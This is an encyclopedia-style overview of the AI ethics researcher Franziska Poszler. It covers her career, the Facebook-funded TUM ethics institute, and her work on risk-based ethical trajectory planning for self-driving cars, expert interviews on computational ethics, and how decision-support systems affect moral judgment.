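# Franziska Poszler: career and research on AI and ethical decisions

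## Education, posts and collaborators

Franziska Poszler is a German researcher in AI ethics. She holds a postdoctoral position at the Chair for Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna. Before that, she spent about seven years at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she received her doctorate in 2024 and published her main papers.

Poszler's work addresses two recurring questions, and TUM's staff page *Franziska Poszler* lists both as examples of her research. The first is how developers can build ethical principles into AI applications, such as the software that determines how much room a self-driving car leaves a cyclist. The second is how decision-support systems (software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision) affect human morality, since people may judge differently, and perhaps less well, once software advises them.

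The question about the machine belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how engineers can make machines act on ethical principles. In her dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), Poszler uses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's definition of the field, in which machine ethicists try to build "artificial moral agents", meaning "technologies able to make moral decisions". Such an agent is a system whose algorithms explicitly use ethical considerations when selecting an action. It needs no consciousness or free will, and it cannot bear responsibility.

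Poszler leaves open whether a machine could ever be a moral agent in the full sense. Her reason is practical. A car on a public road spreads danger among the people around it whether or not anyone programmed it to weigh that danger, so somebody had better think about the weighing beforehand. She also reports a different objection, that nobody can boil ethics down to a set of simple, clear rules. Her reply, which she borrows from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, is that it would be shortsighted to drop the design problem just because the machine lacks genuine moral agency. This works against the worry about consciousness. It does much less against the worry about rules, since a system can have serious ethical effects and still be a poor candidate for a rulebook. (The interview study in the dissertation collects arguments on both sides of that.)

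### From business administration to AI ethics

Poszler studied business administration at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich from October 2012 to July 2016, with a minor in psychology and an exchange semester at Columbia University in New York. From September 2016 to November 2017 she took a master's degree in organisational behaviour at the London School of Economics, and for most of that time she also volunteered in policy and research at the Childhood Trust in London.

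In March 2018 she joined TUM's Chair for Strategy and Organization, under Isabell Welpe, as a research associate. Her publications from those years have little to do with ethics. TUM's older page *Franziska Poszler, M.Sc* lists two, both from 2019: a chapter with Welpe and Ann-Carolin Ritter on blockchain start-ups in logistics, and a German study, with nine co-authors, of the role of start-ups in the innovation system. She also taught a master's seminar on judgment and strategic decision-making, which is about the closest the early record comes to her later subject. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, however, she dates her decision to turn to AI ethics to 2018, and thanks Welpe and Maria Strobel for supporting it.

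Poszler started her new post at TUM's Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics in October 2019. That same month she began a second bachelor's degree, in philosophy, at LMU, which she finished in August 2022. By then she had co-written a paper on the ethics of risk for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

### The chair, the institute and Facebook's money

Poszler now worked for two bodies led by Christoph Lütge, the business ethics chair and the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). Lütge, who has degrees in business informatics and philosophy, has held the chair since 2010 and directs the IEAI, which TUM founded in 2019. The chair studies the ethics of companies and markets. The IEAI brings engineers and computer scientists together with scholars of law, ethics and governance. In the IEAI's *Facebook supports research at TUM*, Lütge said its aim was to develop guidelines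 on the ethical questions of AI for society, industry and legislators. Poszler writes that she was there for the institute's launch "from day one", and thanks Lütge and his colleague Caitlin Corrigan for funding her doctorate through posts at the two bodies.

The institute's first money came from Facebook, whose chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, confirmed the gift at a conference in Munich in January 2019. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) put it at $7.5 million over five years, and TUM gave the sum as 6.5 million euros, "without further specifications". Quiñonero Candela, then a director of applied machine learning at Facebook, added that the company might share tools and expertise and would help offer an industry view of research proposals.

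Critics reacted within days. Williams's *New Statesman* article *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...* (2019) ran under a warning that experts who take money from big technology companies should beware of gagging. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is financing an institute for ethics in Munich"), the German news site netzpolitik.org called the gift a successful piece of marketing.

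That February, Times Higher Education published the fullest exchange, in *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies profess ethics to hold off regulation. She stressed, however, that she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, welcomed industry money for ethics research but said that companies should not think funding it absolves them of responsibility.

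Lütge replied that the agreement left the institute "entirely free" in its research, and that he would not have accepted it otherwise. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Lütge also argued that because the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professorships, the institute would depend less on a second grant and have less reason to avoid annoying the donor. He saw nothing wrong with the gift improving Facebook's reputation if the research made algorithms fairer or safer, but he said the company could not just hand over the money and then ignore the findings.

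The matter also reached two parliaments. In January 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked how TUM would protect the institute's independence (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*). In July she asked for the wording of the contract. The science ministry replied that it did not have the text, but it declared any influence by Facebook impossible, relying on what TUM had told it (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*). The federal government said more generally that outside funding, including from business, does not call the independence of research into question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*).

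German newspapers later reported some terms of the confidential contract. Facebook could stop paying after the first instalment, and TUM needed the company's written approval to appoint a director other than Lütge. Neither term gives Facebook control over research topics, but both give it some leverage even if it never uses it, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance. The risk to Poszler's doctoral work was probably small, because she wrote about self-driving cars, which were not Facebook's business.

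### The dissertation

Poszler submitted *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* in April 2024, and the TUM School of Management accepted it that July with the grade summa cum laude. Lütge was her supervisor and first examiner. Nyholm was the second examiner, and Poszler takes her definitions of machine ethics and artificial moral agents from his books and papers.

She starts from the complaint that AI ethics guidelines rarely give programmers practical instructions. Governments and companies have published many such guidelines, which converge on values such as fairness and safety. The European Commission, for example, advises managing dilemmas in self-driving cars by "shared ethical principles" but leaves open which principles those are.

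Poszler uses a three-layer scheme from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel to turn such words into software. The top layer is a value, such as safety. The middle layer is a norm, which states what the value means in a given setting. For a technology that might leak poison, the norm could be to release as little of it as possible, and for road traffic, to have as few deaths as possible. The bottom layer is a design requirement, such as a function that always keeps the car at a safe distance from others. Engineers can then write the principles in as rules, let the system learn from examples or rewards, or combine the two. Poszler mostly works with explicit principles, which she derives from official guidelines and philosophical theories such as utilitarianism.

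Her dissertation covers both how to do this and how it would affect society, and one of her examples shows why she treats the two together. If a manufacturer programs cars to maximise the number of people who survive a crash, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists may learn to hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to live. This rule penalises careful riders and gives others a reason not to wear helmets, even though it sounds humane.

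Between an introduction and a closing discussion stand three essays, each of which also appeared as a journal article:

| Essay | Method | Co-authors | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Whether and how to formalise ethical principles in AI systems | Interviews with twelve experts | Edy Portmann, Lütge | *AI and Ethics*, 2024 |
| II. Ethical theories for self-driving cars | Review of 101 publications | Maximilian Geisslinger, Johannes Betz, Lütge | *Technology in Society*, 2023 |
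| III. A decision model for hazardous traffic situations | Conceptual and partly mathematical model | Geisslinger, Lütge | *Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2024 |

The three essays move from the general to the specific. One recommendation from the interviews was that developers should treat each application separately and first investigate which principles suit it. Essay II does this for self-driving cars, and Essay III combines the result with legal drafts, technical standards and ethical guidelines to produce a five-step procedure. Poszler had the idea for all three essays and wrote their first and final drafts. Her co-authors commented on the manuscripts. Portmann's team also checked the analysis of the interviews, and Geisslinger checked the analysis of the literature.

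Poszler says she focuses on self-driving cars because lives are at stake, she expects the cars to spread widely, and she reads the European Union's AI legislation as placing them among "high-risk" systems. Road traffic is also a fairly orderly place to start, at least compared with a battlefield, because everyone is supposed to follow the same rules and most people on the road want roughly the same thing.

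Poszler's dissertation sets out possibilities without prescribing one or saying which ethical theory is correct. That choice is defensible in a field with so little agreement, but it limits what a manufacturer can take from the work. An engineer gets a procedure, sample numbers, and a list of value-laden terms that somebody still has to define. The model's example is a simplified, imaginary traffic scene, and Poszler leaves empirical tests of her conceptual models to later research.

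On 27 May 2025 the dissertation won first place in the Roman Herzog Research Prize for the Social Market Economy, worth 20,000 euros. The Roman Herzog Institute, a Munich think tank, gives the prize to young scholars of any discipline. The institute's call, *Roman Herzog Research Prize for the Social Market Economy*, was for work that helps shape the economic and social order. Practical relevance also counts, according to Bielefeld University's notice of the following round, *Roman Herzog Research Prize for the Social Market Economy 2026*. In its report of the ceremony, the IEAI does not quote the jury on Poszler, but it stresses the dissertation's argument that companies answer to society as well as to shareholders and customers, so that a carmaker has obligations to the cyclist outside the car as well as to the passenger inside it.

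### Collaborators

Poszler has degrees in business and philosophy, and her closest collaborators on driving software are engineers. Johannes Betz, Professor of Autonomous Vehicle Systems at TUM, initiated ANDRE, the project on autonomous driving ethics that led to her work on cars. Maximilian Geisslinger, an automotive engineer, worked with her on the project. Markus Lienkamp, also an automotive engineer, joined Poszler and Geisslinger as co-author on a 2021 paper that argues for an ethics of risk and a 2023 paper that presents an algorithm.

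The order of names on the papers suggests who led each one. Geisslinger is first author and Poszler second on the 2021 and 2023 papers with Lienkamp, and the order is reversed on the literature review and the decision model. Poszler's dissertation therefore leaves out the algorithm paper, although it draws on the same collaboration.

Betz told the IEAI that he had also mentored Poszler when she applied for the TUM/Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship for Technology in Society, and that he had supported MoralPLai, her project for a play about AI chatbots, during the application. Portmann, the co-author of the interview study, is a computer scientist. Poszler credits Gari Walkowitz with years of mentoring in her studies and career.

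She worked with Lütge on policy as well as research. She sat on the automotive committee of AI4People, a European initiative on AI ethics, and helped write its guidelines for self-driving vehicles. According to *Dr. Franziska Poszler*, a profile from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), representatives of the European Commission heard the guidelines presented at the initiative's 2020 summit. Lütge, Poszler and five others published a version of the guidelines in 2021.

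### The post in Vienna

By November 2025 Poszler had moved to Vienna. According to the University of Vienna's staff page *Franziska Poszler*, she works on a project about AI ethics in healthcare, including the social and cultural side of ethical AI and its role in mental health support. She remains interested in chatbots as moral dialogue partners, with which users talk through moral questions. The page also says she was previously a doctoral candidate and postdoctoral researcher at TUM, where she worked on UTEM, a project on how decision-support systems affect ethical decisions.

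Her start date is unclear, and the university lists no publications from the new project on that page. In April 2026, bidt still listed her at the chair and the IEAI as leader of MoralPLai, and in June 2026, TUM still listed her as a research associate "since" October 2019, with no end date. These entries are probably out of date. TUM's selection of her papers stops in 2024, and the bidt profile describes the play as still in development, while Vienna describes it as finished. She may have kept a formal tie to TUM for MoralPLai, but the Vienna page doesn't mention a second post.

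## Ethical rules for self-driving cars: argument, algorithm and simulation

Poszler's work on self-driving cars began with the ANDRE project, which Lienkamp and Lütge led and which has since ended. According to IEAI's *ANDRE* (2024), it aimed to find out whether engineers can build ethical behaviour into trajectory planning, the software that chooses a car's path and speed for the next few seconds.

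Software that makes self-driving cars pass cyclists too closely endangers cyclists wherever the manufacturer sells those cars, while a human driver who does the same endangers cyclists on one route. In bidt's *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Poszler calls this "automated morality" and cites its wide reach as one reason to examine the principles behind the software closely.

### From the trolley problem to risk

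Much of the public debate about self-driving cars starts from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that this is a poor model of driving. The deaths in the trolley problem are certain, but a car's software has only probabilities to work with. The car can also take a continuous range of paths, rather than one of two. Finally, the trolley problem tends to leave out how the people got into danger, which may matter in deciding who should bear the risk.

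They prefer an example from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, in which a self-driving car travels between a truck and a cyclist. If the car keeps further from the truck, its passengers are safer and the cyclist is less safe. Its position in the lane determines how much risk each person faces, even though nobody has chosen a victim and most likely nobody will be hurt.

Manufacturers have a reason to favour passengers, since people in Bonnefon's surveys approved of cars that minimise total harm but would rather ride in one that protects them. Geisslinger and colleagues point to a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. They also note that the European Union set a precedent for regulation when it banned bull bars, which made cars more dangerous to people outside them.

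The "ethics of risk" avoids several problems with applying the standard ethical theories to self-driving cars. Fixed rules are easy to explain, but they ignore probabilities, and each unusual case needs another rule. Utilitarian software is easy to write, but it could sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out in 2017. If a car learned virtues from examples, its decisions would be hard to explain after an accident. The ethics of risk works with probabilities and applies to ordinary driving as well as to emergencies. It also fits an exception that the German commission allowed, under which software may aim for fewer victims as long as this is a matter of probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be.

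Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2021 paper combines three principles for distributing it, because each goes wrong alone:

- The Bayes principle minimises the total, so it can load a great deal of risk onto one person.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people, so it would rather have two certain deaths than a slight risk to only one person.
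- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that could befall anyone, however unlikely. It would accept certain harm of 0.99 to a whole crowd to avoid a 1% chance of harm of 1 to one person.

Geisslinger and colleagues then apply their formula to the trolley problem. Equality and maximin both produce a tie, so with any weight on the Bayes principle, the car kills one person instead of five. If each of the five would suffer harm of only 0.2, the Bayes principle produces a tie, and under the other two principles the car hits the group. The dilemma therefore returns once the probabilities reach 1, and in its classic form the formula gives the utilitarian answer. The commission's allowance for probabilities also helps least at that point. The researchers also state that suitable weights would meet three challenges that the philosopher Geoff Keeling raised against a maximin-based crash algorithm,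 but they don't supply the weights.

Following the AI4People guidelines that Poszler helped write, the team's algorithm treats safety as the highest objective and estimates harm separately for protected road users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones.

### How the algorithm chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned the argument into open-source software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They published the journal version under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2023). The software works in four steps.

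The software first generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to each person. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain those predictions are, which yields the collision probabilities. Harm depends mainly on how much a crash would change a person's speed. That change equals the speed at which the two parties meet, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass, so a cyclist hit by a car undergoes a change of nearly the full meeting speed. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the result into the probability of a serious injury, which serves as the harm value. The calculation does not include age, gender or property damage. Since risk varies along a trajectory, the software keeps the highest value for each person.

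Second, it sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. One test is whether a trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. The car can take a trajectory above the limit only when there is no better one, because a car that was allowed no risk could never move.

Third, it calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available level. For valid trajectories, it adds up risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car makes progress). If no valid trajectory exists, it counts only risk.

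Fourth, the car starts on the best-scoring trajectory, and the software plans again. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes a version that looks two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

Most of the ethics is in the risk cost. For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ, it has four parts:

- Bayes cost, B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n, the average risk.
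- Equality cost, E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people.
- Maximin cost, M = (the largest harm to anyone)^γ. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the term, which would otherwise swamp the others because it ignores the usually tiny probabilities.
- Responsibility discount, D = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where r is a person's share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

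The total is w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − (w₁/n)D, where the w's are weights.

The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk faced by a person who caused the danger. To assign it, the software works out the area each road user can reach both physically and legally. A pedestrian who crosses on red leaves that area and takes on some responsibility. Motorised road users always carry a little responsibility, because their mass and speed make traffic dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, though they concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

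The preprint's total has a misprint that repeats the Bayes cost where the responsibility discount belongs. The formula above follows Geisslinger's dissertation, which also divides the discount by n. That division matters more than the misprint because an undivided discount can exceed the Bayes cost. If there are two people and one has a responsibility of 0.6, the Bayes cost adds half of that person's risk, but the undivided discount subtracts 0.6 of it. Putting that person at greater risk would then lower the sum of the two terms. Geisslinger recognises this problem, and dividing by n removes it.

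### A worked example

Suppose that a car can take path A or path B past a cyclist. On both paths, a collision would cause harm of 0.2 to the car's occupant and 0.5 to the cyclist. The three weights are all 1, nobody gets a responsibility discount, and comfort and mobility cost the same either way. (The numbers are invented, and far higher than in normal traffic.)

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
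| Occupant: probability × harm | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Cyclist: probability × harm | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Bayes cost (average) | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Equality cost (difference) | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Bayes + equality | 0.070 | 0.045 |

The maximin cost is the same on both paths because the worst harm is 0.5 on each. If only average risk counted, the car would take path A. The equality cost leads it to take path B instead, where the occupant bears 0.02 more risk and the cyclist 0.01 less.

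Many people would accept that trade, but the same weights also allow a worse one. If a path C is the same as path A except that the occupant's collision probability is 0.20, the occupant's risk rises to 0.04 and the cyclist's stays at 0.05. The average is then 0.045 and the difference 0.010, for a total of 0.055, so the formula ranks C above A even though C is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. It happens here when the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight.

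### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignores risk.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard planner for every group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same and clearly lowered the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users (those without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians and cyclists).

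The crashes in the simulation gave weaker support, since total harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would also count against the planner, because it uses that model to make its choices.

The other road users in these scenarios followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car. Some could slowly run into the back of it, which a real driver would normally avoid. The team therefore did not test the responsibility discount, the most contentious part of the formula. Many of the hand-made scenarios are deliberately hard, so the harm totals are weak evidence about everyday traffic.

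### Asking people for the weights

The team left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to be settled by social agreement, and named user studies as the next step. In a later user study, Geisslinger's online Ethical Vehicle Experiment, participants chose nine times between two ways of distributing risk over two strangers, without knowing which stranger they might be. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

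After Geisslinger removed people who had answered too quickly, 247 of 273 participants remained. Their average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. For about 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people answered at random. So the three principles describe these participants fairly well.

But the participants, whom Geisslinger recruited largely through LinkedIn and the journal article, were mostly young German men. Their answers varied widely, and he acknowledges that an average is a compromise rather than the consensus he wanted. He suggests that future studies ask people whether they find a given setting acceptable.

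The survey weights avoid the levelling-down problem because equality gets far less than half the weight of Bayes. In the worked example they still narrowly favour path B. Its cost is about 0.0199, against 0.0207 for the other path, before adding the maximin cost, which is the same for both.

Geisslinger then ran the 2,000 scenarios again with these weights, and also with each principle alone. The table adds up the harm from all simulated crashes:

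| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

This is better evidence for the ethical planner than the first test. Harm to vulnerable road users is less than half its level under the selfish planner, while harm to the self-driving car rises by about 6%. However, harm to other motorists also rises, from 3.16 to 4.23.

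The Bayes principle alone does slightly better than the mixture in every column except the one for vulnerable road users, where it does 0.08 worse. Maximin alone is nearly as bad as ignoring risk altogether. The case for combining the principles therefore rests much more on the thought experiments than on these results.

Geisslinger also tested different limits on the maximum acceptable risk. A limit of one in 100,000 cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. He suspects harm rose because the other vehicles' movements were fixed in the simulation, so they did not brake for a car that slowed down or stopped to be careful, and hit it.

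### Objections and later work

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in the same journal a few months later, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that the algorithm takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

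The first charge seems fair, at least for maximin. Rawls argued for it as a way to choose the basic rules of a society, which is very different from deciding how a car should pass a cyclist. Geisslinger and Poszler could answer the second charge by saying that they combine the principles because of this conflict, and Geisslinger's dissertation makes a similar argument. But that only partly answers the charge, because a weighted sum always produces a decision, whether or not anyone can justify the weights. The team does not appear to have published a direct reply.

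Poszler had presented ANDRE at a Munich workshop of the critics' project, Emergency-VRD, as IEAI reported. Neither group would leave it to engineers to decide whom self-driving cars should save. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair insist in their later book that the public has to decide, and Poszler and her co-authors likewise want society to set the weights.

In a representative German survey by Krügel and Uhl, participants chose driving manoeuvres in various traffic situations and were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This gives some support to the ethical planner's shift of risk from other road users to passengers, and suggests that passengers may be less selfish about small risks than about crash dilemmas.

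Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the 2023 algorithm considers risk only from the car's own perspective, even though two road users may face different risks from the same encounter. For example, a car's sensors may accurately track a driver who has the car in her blind spot and does not know it is about to cut in. They also say that the algorithm ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side.

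The point about the blind spot is good, and the 2023 algorithm does not address it. The point about harm looks mistaken, since the algorithm estimates each party's harm separately, based on the parties' masses and whether they have any protection.

Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to others and can minimise the car's risk, everyone else's, or both together. In 683 CommonRoad scenarios, minimising both raised the car's calculated risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with minimising only its own, and lowered the risk for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall results. These figures compare settings of the same planner, so they don't show that it beats the 2023 algorithm. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any models of it yet.

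According to their methods section, they predicted traffic with the same neural network as Geisslinger and colleagues, and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and were overconfident about the first moments. They replaced such predictions with those of a simpler model. The 2023 algorithm takes its collision probabilities from that network, so its risk figures may be less reliable than they look. This may matter more for the older work than the main criticism does.

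A TUM press release on Presseportal announced street tests with the university's research vehicle, EDGAR. The algorithm had not yet run in a real vehicle when Geisslinger submitted his dissertation in October 2023, and no results from such tests seem to have come out since. His prototype needed about 145% more computing time per trajectory than the standard planner. Estimating the risks took nearly all of the extra time, and weighing them by the ethical principles took about 0.1% of it.

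## Literature reviews and expert interviews on AI and moral decisions

The driving algorithm combines three principles that Poszler and her colleagues chose by argument. In 2023 and 2024 she also published two literature reviews and an interview study on other scholars' views about building ethics into machines and taking moral advice from them. Such studies are good for collecting arguments and plausible mechanisms, but they can't show how large or common an effect is, since scholars may repeat a worry only because they find it plausible.

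### Ethical theories for self-driving cars

*Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles* (2023), by Poszler, Geisslinger, Betz and Lütge, reviews the literature on the ethics of autonomous driving. The field was young; Hölzer, citing the review, dates its first publication to 2014. The team analysed the formal features of the literature and then sorted its content into themes. They listed the advantages and disadvantages of each ethical theory under three headings: social, moral or legal, and functional.

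In the interview study, Poszler and her co-authors name the main ethical theories that scholars have proposed for AI systems in general. In consequentialism, best known in the form of utilitarianism, whether an action is right depends on its results. In deontology it depends on duties and rules, in virtue ethics on the character the action expresses, and in contractualism on principles that people could agree on.

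Scholars had not agreed on which theory should guide self-driving cars, and the team developed a model that integrates several. The decision model in Poszler's dissertation also draws on a mix of principles. It starts by assessing risk, adjusts the calculation to how critical the situation is, and considers responsibility and the protection of vulnerable road users. In *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge also ask which theories could guide the decision process and which values need further investigation.

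Kirchmair and Paulo object that the driving algorithm's principles can conflict with each other, and the same objection could also be raised against mixing ethical theories. One expert in the interview study recommended a mix but warned that theories from different families turn out to be "pairwise inconsistent" in practice.

### Twelve experts on writing ethics into machines

For *Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems* (2024), Poszler, Portmann and Lütge interviewed twelve researchers from philosophy, AI and the cognitive sciences between November 2022 and February 2023. They looked for experts by searching Google Scholar for terms such as "computational ethics", their name for translating ethical principles into computer code. Because such a search favours people already invested in the idea, they also asked interviewees to suggest others, including harsh critics. Eleven experts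 spoke over Zoom for about 50 minutes on average, and one answered in writing.

Poszler coded the transcripts without a ready-made list of categories. She labelled passages line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and sorted the themes by the question they addressed. An AI feature of the coding software supplied another 482 usable labels, which she compared with her own to find gaps. Researchers who didn't know the research question also matched passages to labels, and the team sent the interviewees a draft for comment.

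The first of two questions the experts discussed was whether anyone should build or use artificial moral agents at all. Eight of the twelve said that such systems could correct for flawed human judgment. As an example, one said that software could point out the pattern to doctors who prescribe less painkiller to people with dark skin and sincerely deny doing so. Five mentioned that machines can decide faster or more precisely.

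Six experts feared that people would rely too heavily on the systems, and six feared that systems that keep learning could drift from the values their designers gave them. Four worried that nobody would be accountable for a bad decision, since a court or an employer cannot hold a machine responsible in the usual ways. Four objected to the idea of an "ethical" machine because it could mislead people about what the technology is.

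The other question was whether programmers should use computational ethics to build these systems. These were the most common points on each side:

| For | Experts | Against | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control which values the system follows | 9 | Code cannot capture ethics in full | 10 |
| Practitioners see the need for it | 8 | It can reinforce human biases | 9 |
| Law or public pressure may require it | 7 | Nobody knows which principles are right | 8 |
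| Systems can consider morally relevant facts | 6 | Companies resist it or don't ask for it | 8 |
| The attempt teaches people about ethics | 5 | The technology is not mature enough | 8 |

These numbers don't measure how many experts agree with each point, because the experts answered open questions and someone who did not raise a point may still agree with it. The case against computational ethics is also not stronger merely because it has thirteen arguments and the case in favour has eight.

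Supporters argued that machines already make decisions with moral consequences, and that leaving ethics out of the code does not remove those consequences. One expert said that a military drone will kill many more civilians if it does not account for a hospital next to its target. This is a good argument for building ethics into a system that people will use anyway, but a much weaker one for using the system at all.

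The sceptics mainly argued that ethics depends on context. One expert pointed to end-of-life decisions, which doctors and family reach together by exchanging arguments, not by comparing numbers. Four experts feared that programmers would concentrate on the parts of ethics that can be written as code and neglect the rest. One expert also shared Poszler's worry about scale, since a bias in the code could affect hundreds of thousands of cars.

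Eight experts said that practitioners see the need to design for values, and eight said that companies resist formal ethics or don't demand it, so at least four must have said both. One of them had worked with practitioners who wanted ethical input but objected when it became a framework with steps to follow, saying that they wanted to stay free and creative.

The team turned the experts' advice into a procedure for companies:

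1. Choose a technical approach: rules, learning or both.
2. Decide which principles to use and who should choose them.
3. Translate the principles into code.
4. Set limits on where the system may operate and how much it may decide alone.
5. Test it before putting it on the market.
6. Check whether it follows the intended values in use, and correct it if it does not.
7. Explain its principles and limits to users.

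Governments, universities and funders can help with regulation, money, research and training that combines ethics with engineering. Eleven experts wanted to limit the system's autonomy, and eleven wanted a range of people to help choose the principles. One proposed that ethicists first rule out the indefensible options and then let the public respond to the rest. Another warned against reusing a system for a different task, even one as similar as allocating livers instead of kidneys.

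Most of the steps are sound engineering practice for any risky product. The second step is the hard one, and the procedure offers little help when the people involved disagree. The team has not tested the procedure in a company.

In their conclusion, Poszler, Portmann and Lütge call the question of whether to do this at all "more trivial" than how to do it. They attribute the emphasis on "how" to the experts, but quote only one who says this. Another expert considered the existing methods too unreliable for use outside experiments, and that objection deserves an answer before a company starts on the first step.

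### How advice from software could change moral judgment

Poszler's third paper, *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024), is about the people who use the software. It grew out of her bachelor's thesis and addresses the same question as her UTEM project at TUM. Poszler and Lange searched three databases for literature up to the end of 2023 and found 1,731 records, or 1,211 without duplicates. They kept 34 and found 11 more by following citations. They read all 45 in full and coded them in much the same way as the interviews.

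The framework Poszler and Lange built from the 45 publications is mostly a set of hypotheses, as they acknowledge, because only five of the publications contained empirical research. It traces a system's influence through four stages.

The influence starts with the people who create the system and the properties of the system itself. For example, developers may choose biased training data, and the system may be too complex for users to see the bias.

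The next stage is how the system guides its user. "Process-oriented" systems help users think but leave the conclusion open. They may supply facts, ask for reasons, point out contradictions, or warn users that they are tired. "Outcome-oriented" systems steer users towards a decision that follows from principles fixed in advance. Either the user chooses these principles ("participatory") or the programmers do ("heteronomous").

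The third stage is the system's direct effect on the user. Poszler and Lange draw on the psychologist James Rest, who divided moral decisions into noticing a moral issue, reasoning about it, forming an intention, and acting. A system may improve or weaken a person's deliberation, motivation to act, autonomy (here, the ability to decide by one's own principles), and final action.

Finally, in the long term, people across society may lose moral skills, moral progress may slow because systems keep repeating the values built into them, and it may become unclear who is responsible for a decision.

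Poszler and Lange predict that process-oriented systems are better for deliberation, autonomy and moral progress, and that outcome-oriented ones erode skills and blur responsibility more. They don't predict that either type is better for motivation, which they think depends more on whether a system engages the emotions, for instance through virtual reality. They also expect either type could lead to good or bad actions.

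Some of these predictions are nearly true by definition. If an outcome-oriented system is one that gives its user little part in the decision, it isn't surprising that the user deliberates less. Whether this harms the user's judgment later, without the system, is an empirical question.

### A doctor with a triage tool

One of Poszler and Lange's examples is a tool that recommends how to allocate scarce medical resources by the principle "sickest first". Suppose a doctor has one intensive care bed and two patients. Ana is sicker, but Ben is more likely to survive if he gets the bed.

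If programmers built "sickest first" into the tool, it recommends Ana. The doctor may not notice that another reasonable principle, saving as many lives as possible, favours Ben. If the training data included few patients like Ben, the tool may also underestimate how ill he is. A doctor who simply accepts the recommendation saves time but gets less practice at weighing such cases. If the decision turns out badly, the doctor can blame the tool, and its maker can reply that the doctor had the final say.

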